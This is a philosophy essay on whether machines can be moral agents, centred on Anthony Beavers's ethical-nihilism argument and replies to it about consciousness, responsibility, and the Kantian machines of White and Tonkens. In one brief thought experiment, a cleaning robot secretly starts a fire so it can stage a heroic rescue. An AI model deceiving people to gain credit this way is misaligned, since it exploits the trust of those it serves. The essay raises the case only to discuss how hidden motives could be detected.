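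A robot without an inner life could act intentionally, because beliefs, desires and intentions need not feel like anything. Someone can believe for years that Switzerland is a country without any accompanying experience. The robot could also possess moral concepts, including pain, since it could know that people want to avoid pain and that causing it is bad. It could respond to moral reasons. Semler's example is a man choosing between a quick way home that would injure a bystander and a slower one that would harm nobody. To respond properly, he has to notice that the quick route would injure someone, treat that as a reason against taking it, and be ready to choose differently if the facts change. The robot could also understand why an act is wrong, in the sense that it could explain this in its own words and apply the explanation to a new case. Semler concludes that such a robot could be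 praiseworthy, even if it took no pleasure in being congratulated.

Opponents reply that some of these capacities depend on feeling. According to Semler, Kenneth Himma (2009) held that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and Carissa Véliz (2021) called algorithms "moral zombies" because, without sentience, they lack autonomy and cannot respond to reasons. In Véliz's view, a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of the reasons that move it. Semler answers that people often do the right thing without feeling any pull, or despite strong feelings to the contrary, and nobody thinks them less moral for it. This shows that people can make particular moral decisions without feeling, but not that someone who had never felt anything could have learned what moral reasons are.

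Psychopaths seem to be a test case. Elisa Aaltola (2014) pointed out that they are often good at working out what others feel but do not share those feelings, whereas autistic people tend to share others' feelings but may have trouble working out what they are. She inferred that moral agency depends on sharing others' feelings. Semler responds that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. That is plausible, since courts convict them, but the courts could be wrong to hold them responsible, so the case does not settle much.

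Semler also relies on the possibility of a "philosophical zombie", a being that functions exactly like a human but has no experience. Functionalists, who think that having a mind consists only in having the right organisation, deny that such a being is possible. On their view, a robot with all of Semler's capacities might be conscious, and nobody could build the robot that Semler describes.

If Semler is right, Beavers has combined two different things under interiority. Guilt and the felt pull of duty are experiences, but intentions and an understanding of why an act is wrong may not be. Semler argues that moral agency does not require the first group but does require the second. He thinks a machine with only the second could be morally responsible, and such a machine would have much more inside it than a till or anything else that merely satisfies Beavers's definition. Showing that moral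 agency does not require consciousness would therefore not show that outward behaviour is enough.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks both sides overlook how personal ethics is. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita and imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father's organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that reliably predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow expects readers to find Adam foolish and shallow, but not to think the same of a man who used an app to calculate his mortgage payments or trusted a good mechanic with his car. Anyone competent could do the sums or the repair, but the decision about the father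 is Adam's, and so is any later remorse.

Sparrow accepts that it is sensible to ask for moral advice, but he says that theoretical advice, such as an explanation of expected utility that anyone could give, is often "mere words". In his view, the most helpful advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice, because its force depends partly on the speaker's life and on whether their face and manner show that they are serious. A machine has no such life to draw on, so Sparrow concludes that it can offer only a shallow imitation of ethics.

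Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies with a different version of the story. Adam is too distressed to decide, and time is running out. An AI called Hal has observed him for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Hal detects that he needs help and offers advice, and Adam agrees, on reflection, that Hal is best placed to judge what he should do given his own values and his father's. Gogoshin expects readers not to blame Adam this time, and points out that he remains responsible for the decision. Gogoshin also argues that in daily life people fail morally through weakness, selfishness or inattention more often than through ignorance, and that a machine might be better than people at following its own advice. The speaker's life history need not matter, since a moral message printed on a tea towel can make someone think again, whoever wrote it.

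The new story makes it reasonable for Adam to consult a machine, but it does not make the machine an ethical authority. As Gogoshin concedes, Hal may have no values of its own. Its advice is what Adam himself would think if he could think clearly, so it is more like a diary than a wise friend. The tea towel is a better objection. Aharoni's participants did not know who had written the passages they judged, and they still found some more persuasive than others. Sparrow can answer that it is easier to be persuaded about an imaginary robbery than about one's own father. But his example is about advice, and many of the machines that concern Beavers, such as driverless cars, have to act without advising anyone, so people do not need to find them wise.

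### A difference in kind

PhilArchive lists Fabio Fossa's *Artificial Moral Agents: Moral Mentors or Sensible Tools?* (2018) among the works that cite *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*. Fossa examines the assumption that connects Beavers's machines to human beings, which is that artificial moral agents (AMAs) and human moral agents do not differ in kind. He calls this the Continuity Approach and contrasts it with a Discontinuity Approach, on which AMAs are best understood as tools. He accepts that machine ethicists need continuity as a working assumption, but thinks discontinuity gives a clearer picture of what AMAs are.

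If Fossa is right, people can call a machine moral without changing what they expect of each other. Aristotle observed that we call both people and diets healthy, but a diet is healthy only because it helps make people healthy. The existence of healthy diets does not show that a person can be healthy without a working heart. Similarly, a moral machine could be one that reliably does what conscientious people would want it to do. Even if the machine had no conscience, its designers and users would need one, because otherwise there would be no standard for it to meet. Beavers can draw conclusions about people from the case of machines only if "moral" means the same thing for both, and his definition assumes that it does.

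Tsung-Hsing Ho (2022) argues that humans and robots would differ morally even if we judged both by behaviour. Humans have relationships in which they can resent, forgive and blame one another, and Ho thinks these relationships give them reasons for acting that robots lack. He applies this to paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. On such a view, it might be permissible for an old friend to hide a smoker's cigarettes but wrong for a household robot to do so, even though the act and its results are the same. We would then need to know what kind of agent was acting to judge whether it had acted rightly.

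## Responsibility, ethical nihilism and Beavers's change of mind

Under the sufficiency argument, a machine can be moral without being responsible for what it does. Beavers thinks we are obliged to build machines that way. In his 2012 essay for the American Philosophical Association, he gives his reasons in a five-step "paradox of automated moral agency".

1. If we build autonomous machines, we have a prima facie duty to make them responsible moral agents (RMAs). A prima facie duty is one that holds unless a weightier duty stands against it.
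2. An RMA must be able to fail in its moral obligations as well as to meet them.
3. An artificial moral agent (AMA) that is also an RMA must therefore be able to fail by design.
4. It would be a moral failure to release machines that are able to fail in their moral obligations.
5. We therefore have a duty to build AMAs that are not RMAs.

Beavers counts any machine that guides itself as autonomous, including a car's automatic brakes and a dishwasher that stops when it senses that the job is done. Some machines already write part of their own code, and designers cannot foresee every situation, so the machines will have to make some moral evaluations themselves. If one of them does harm, someone should answer for it. Beavers thinks it would be cruel to blame the designers, just as it would be cruel to blame parents for their children's moral failures. He also rejects the suggestion that designers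 should not make machines autonomous, because the same reasoning would imply that people should not have children.

White holds that engineers should answer for the mistakes of their "offspring". The comparison with parents is poor, since parents cannot specify a child in advance, test it before release or recall it afterwards. It also counts against step 4. Every healthy child will grow up able to do wrong, so if it is wrong to release such agents, it is wrong to have children. Beavers treats that conclusion as absurd when he defends step 1.

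### Does the paradox hold?

One of the best objections to Beavers draws on the idea of prima facie duties, which W. D. Ross made famous in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Someone who has promised to meet a friend and passes an accident on the way has a duty to keep the promise and a duty to help. The duty to help is weightier, but having both duties is not a contradiction. Similarly, a duty to make machines responsible can give way to a duty not to release dangerous ones. Beavers has described a conflict of duties, not a paradox, and he needs to show which duty is weightier.

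In 1969 Harry Frankfurt denied that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and will force him to if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones performs the act for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems as responsible for it as he would have been without Black. An engineer could similarly give a robot a safety device that takes over only when the robot is about to do wrong. When the robot helps a patient for its own reasons, the device plays no part, and on Frankfurt's view the robot could deserve credit. Critics reply that Jones can still begin to decide otherwise, so he has some alternative left. Even if the robot has the same alternative, it does not endanger the patient, because the device prevents it from carrying out a wrong choice.

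Susan Wolf argued in 1980 that praise and blame have different requirements. We do not think less of a nurse for being so honest that she could not falsify a patient's record, but it would be unfair to blame someone who could not have acted well. If Wolf is right, an agent that cannot do wrong can still be responsible for the good it does, provided it acts for the right reasons. The angel in Beavers's Cincinnati talk might meet this condition, but the automatic till would not.

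Step 4 also equates being able to fail with being likely to fail. Surgeons are able to harm patients deliberately, but hospitals employ them because very few ever do. One surgical robot might be capable of wrongdoing but harm one patient in a million, while another might have no moral capacities but harm one in a thousand through malfunction. Step 4 implies that we should condemn the first robot, yet most patients would choose it. A machine without responsibility can still fail, although its failures no longer count as failures of obligation.

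Beavers may not be able to get the machine he wants in step 5 either. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adapts an argument by the psychologist Bertram Malle that fixed rules will never be enough for robots that deal with people, who are creative and hard to predict. Even self-service checkouts need a human supervisor for unusual cases. A robot that could manage such situations would have to learn, and one that used what it learned to pursue its goals would show choice and intentional action. An engineer trying to build a useful robot might therefore build one that is at least partly responsible. Søvik, of the MF Norwegian School of Theology, argues that even robots without consciousness can be morally responsible to some degree. Beavers leaves little room for degrees, because he defines an RMA as *fully* responsible.

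All that remains of the paradox is the sensible advice not to give a machine the capacity for wrongdoing just to have someone to blame.

### Why want responsible people?

In *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?*, Beavers only asks why we should want for people what we do not want for robots. In the 2012 essay he goes much further, answering that, to be consistent, we cannot want people to be responsible agents either. Responsibility, with its praise and blame, looks to him like "a solution of last resort" for creatures that are morally broken, and he thinks we should repair them if we can.

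The problem is familiar from theology. One traditional explanation of why God allows evil is that a world of free creatures who sometimes do wrong is better than a world of well-behaved automata. In 1955 J. L. Mackie asked why God could not have made people who always freely choose the good. Beavers puts the engineer in God's position. Andrea Berber's *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil* (2023), which cites *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, suggests that we may therefore have to choose between a world with less evil and our status as moral agents.

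Consistency does not require anyone to accept Beavers's conclusion. An engineer who decides not to build a responsible machine wrongs nobody, because the machine does not exist yet. But people do exist, and most of them would object to a proposal to remove their capacity to decide how to act. Beavers sees part of the difficulty. He imagines a state that forces its citizens at gunpoint to act morally, and says that they would deserve no credit. He then imagines people whose genes make them good, but who feel as free as we do when they choose to act rightly. Whether these people would have lost anything depends on the dispute between Frankfurt, Wolf and their critics, which Beavers does not settle. Even if they would be no worse off than we are, that would show only that we could accept such people, not that responsibility is a defect.

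### The toaster and the engineer

Beavers thinks the meaning of responsibility is already changing. In his 2009 review of *Moral Machines*, he gave the example of a defective toaster that bursts into flames and burns down a house. The toaster is causally responsible for the fire, a weak sense of responsibility that implies no praise or blame. The toaster is not immoral, but the engineer who designed it may have been irresponsible, and so may be morally responsible. According to an online summary of *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, the chapter's argument ends with moral responsibility reduced to causal responsibility, so that people would be responsible for their acts only in the way the toaster was responsible for the fire.

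In 2012 he named three signs of this change. Institutions confuse ethics with codes of conduct, some neuroscientists and courts attribute immoral behaviour to defects in the brain, and engineers are building moral machines. He thinks the aim in each case is to stop the bad behaviour rather than find someone to blame.

The courts are a bad example for Beavers. When a judge treats a defendant leniently because of a brain tumour, the judge assumes that a healthy defendant would have deserved worse. If only causes mattered, the tumour would be no excuse, because the defendant caused the harm either way. Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist and magistrate, proposed something like a purely causal system in 1963. Courts would first ask only whether the accused had done the act, and would consider the accused's state of mind afterwards, when deciding how to prevent a repetition. Her idea did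 not depend on robots, and English courts still consider intent before they convict anyone of murder.

Writers on computing also distinguish the two kinds of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* separates three questions: which people played a causal role in a harm, whether they were at fault, and who is liable to punishment or compensation. Porter's thesis on harms caused by autonomous systems gives four conditions for moral responsibility: a degree of causal responsibility, the capacities of an agent, control and knowledge, of which the toaster meets only the first.

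In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his flight. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused to pay. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure that the chatbot was accurate. The chatbot caused the mistake, as the toaster caused the fire, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. One small claim cannot show how the concept of responsibility will develop, but in this case only the airline wanted to change it, and it had a financial reason to do so.

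### Is it nihilism?

The best-known version of moral nihilism in the usual sense is the error theory Mackie defended in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). According to Mackie, when people say that murder is wrong, they mean to report an objective fact, but there are no such facts, so what they say is false. In *Moral Nihilism and its Implications*, Krellenstein (2017) starts from the related complaint that philosophy has never found a widely accepted justification for moral judgements.

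Beavers's ethical nihilism is almost the reverse of Mackie's view. In the world Beavers fears, murder is still wrong but conscience has disappeared. An error theorist like Mackie can still have a conscience and lie awake with guilt after betraying a friend, while believing that no objective fact corresponds to that guilt.

Whether the loss of conscience amounts to ethical nihilism depends on what one thinks morality is for. To a Kantian, who finds moral worth only in acting from duty, a world without conscience would contain no morality, however well everyone behaved. A utilitarian may see little to regret. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in 1961 that the point of blame is its effect on future conduct. His example was a schoolboy, Tommy, who has not done his homework. If Tommy is lazy, threatening him may work. If he is merely stupid, threatening him is silly because it will not make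 him cleverer. On this account, we can hold people responsible without supposing that they deserve to suffer, and we still have a reason not to blame a toaster, since blame cannot change how it behaves.

Smart's account is therefore a third option, which Beavers overlooks when he treats causal responsibility as the only alternative to the traditional kind. A society that followed Smart would keep praise, blame and punishment, and could use them on any machine that responded to them. "Nihilism" is too strong a word for that, but Beavers is right that something would be missing. People who have been betrayed usually want the traitor to understand what he did, not just to behave better next time. P. F. Strawson described in 1962 what it is like to give up on this and regard a person as someone to manage, cure or train. He called it the objective attitude, and thought that we can take it towards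 anyone for a while but could hardly live with it permanently. Beavers recommends something close to it when he says that we should act as physicians and heal ourselves.

### White's machine with a conscience

Jeffrey White wrote the fullest direct response to Beavers. It began as a long draft in about 2014, and the journal AI and Society published it in 2022 as two papers, both of which cite *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*. White thinks the way to avoid ethical nihilism is to build machines with a conscience.

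The obstacle is an argument Ryan Tonkens published in 2009. Tonkens asked whether anyone could build a machine that was a moral agent by Kant's standards, which require it to be rational and free. If engineers fail, they have made a tool that still needs human direction. If they succeed, they have violated Kant's ethics by treating a rational being merely as a means, because they made it to serve human purposes. They have also asked it to follow rules that would not have permitted its creation. A consistent Kantian machine would have to conclude that its own existence was morally abhorrent. It would also be free to do wrong, and Tonkens thought machine ethicists wanted a robot that could not do wrong.

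In reply, White turns to Laszlo Versenyi, who argued from the same principles in 1974 and reached the opposite conclusion. For Kant, rational agency makes someone an end in themselves, whatever kind of body they have. People who could bring more moral agents into the world but chose not to would be neglecting one of their natural gifts. White adds that an engineer who makes such a machine in good conscience, and leaves it free to pursue its own moral ends, is not treating it merely as a means. Other Kantians disagree. In *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, Benossi and Bernecker argue that robots cannot meet Kant's standards, and that preventing them from becoming moral persons is permissible because the intention behind doing so respects human life and its rational nature.

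White's machine would govern itself as a good monarch governs a country, making laws that bind the monarch too. Kant called the community of all such lawgivers the kingdom of ends. The machine would compare its situation, and the results of its possible actions, with this ideal. A gap would produce tension and a close fit would produce harmony, and the machine would move towards harmony much as a living body moves towards states that keep it alive. White calls this mechanism conscience. Engineers could display it with a light that turned from blue to red as the machine considered worse actions. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* starts from a similar idea of autonomy, on which ethics is an internal constraint rather than one that others impose on the agent.

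The display is meant to reveal motives that behaviour alone can hide. White imagines a cleaning robot that stops work to rescue a neighbour's cat from a burning house. We would admire it until we learned that it had started the fire to look like a hero. Reading the robot's conscience might expose the trick, but the light would show only how well an action fitted the machine's ideal, and the ideal might be wrong. White mentions a robot zealot that would feel great urgency about making the world fit its vision, and its light could stay blue throughout.

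White also claims too much for his machines. He says they would be perfectly reliable and describes one as "an artificial moral angel", but Beavers points out that angels are not moral agents in Kant's system. Elsewhere, White insists that moral agency needs a tension between desire and duty. If that tension is real, the machine might give way to desire, as Tonkens worries. If the machine can never give way, Beavers's objection applies. White could answer that objection with Wolf's view of praise, but Kant does not share that view.

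The proposal only partly answers ethical nihilism. It shows that building moral machines need not encourage people to think conscience is dispensable, since a designer might find that a machine needs one. But White holds that the machine's conscience need not feel like anything, so long as it has the right effects. When Beavers spoke of what we might lose, he meant the felt weight of responsibility, and a machine without that feeling might still lead people to think guilt is optional. Also, nobody has built White's machine. Beavers worries about simpler machines that merely behave well, and the possibility of a better one will not make them disappear.

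### From worry to necessity

Beavers, meanwhile, was changing his mind. In July 2011 he was still asking what we would lose by making ethics computable. By the spring of 2012 he seemed ready to accept that loss. His essay for the American Philosophical Association begins by claiming that if we can build a machine that makes human beings more moral, we have a prima facie duty to build it. He argues that we already try to make people moral by teaching children guilt and shame, punishing wrongdoers and fighting supposedly moral wars. He thinks this may be the "most difficult, unproductive, and possibly even immoral way" to do it. He wonders whether Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which the state engineers its citizens to be content, might be a utopia after all, and writes that he is "beginning to think" traditional ethics is not worth saving.

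Beavers still believed that moral machinery was undermining conscience and accountability, and he had found no flaw in his earlier argument, but he had become less sure that their benefits outweighed their drawbacks. He also kept one important reservation. He says that the goal of ethics is to make itself obsolete, but that it should do so by creating a moral community rather than by people defining ethics out of existence.

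That reservation makes his new duty harder to interpret. If making people "more moral" means only improving their behaviour, then a machine that frightened everyone into honesty would fulfil the duty. Beavers notices this himself when he replaces "machine" with "nation" and finds that the duty might then require a totalitarian state. If making people more moral means giving them better motives, the machine has to strengthen the inner life he has just called inessential.

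Beavers (2021) went further in *Concerning a Machine Command Theory of Ethics*, a talk he gave at the University of Pittsburgh in November 2021. He described moving from worrying about the harm that moral machines might do to conventional ethics to thinking that they "might prove morally necessary". He proposed that an artificial intelligence might be better than conventional moral theories at determining moral rules and making them known, and called research on the idea urgent and possibly obligatory. The Center for Philosophy of Science, where he was a visiting fellow, describes the theory as partly analogous to divine command theory, which holds that an act is right because God commands it.

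Plato raised the classic difficulty for divine command theory in the *Euthyphro*: does God command acts because they are right, or are they right because God commands them? "Determining" moral rules has the same ambiguity, since it can mean discovering them or deciding what they are. If the machine discovers them, rightness does not depend on its commands, and the machine is an unusually good adviser. If its commands make acts right, it is hard to see how it could do better than the theories of Kant or Mill, because there is no independent standard for comparing them. Robert Adams tried to protect divine command theory in the 1970s by specifying that the commands must come from a loving God. Beavers could likewise require a benevolent machine, but someone would first have to work out what benevolence is and how to build it in, which is a large part of the problem the machine was supposed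 to solve.

The adviser is the more plausible version, and it threatens conscience less than the machines Beavers worried about in 2011. Christian Herzog (2021), who also cites *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, warns that using AMAs too early could narrow the range of ethical arguments people consider and lower the value they place on character. That could happen with an adviser too. But the adviser would only issue rules, and people would still need some reason to follow them when nobody was looking. Conscience would survive if that reason was guilt, but not if it was fear, as in Beavers's example of a state that holds its citizens at gunpoint.
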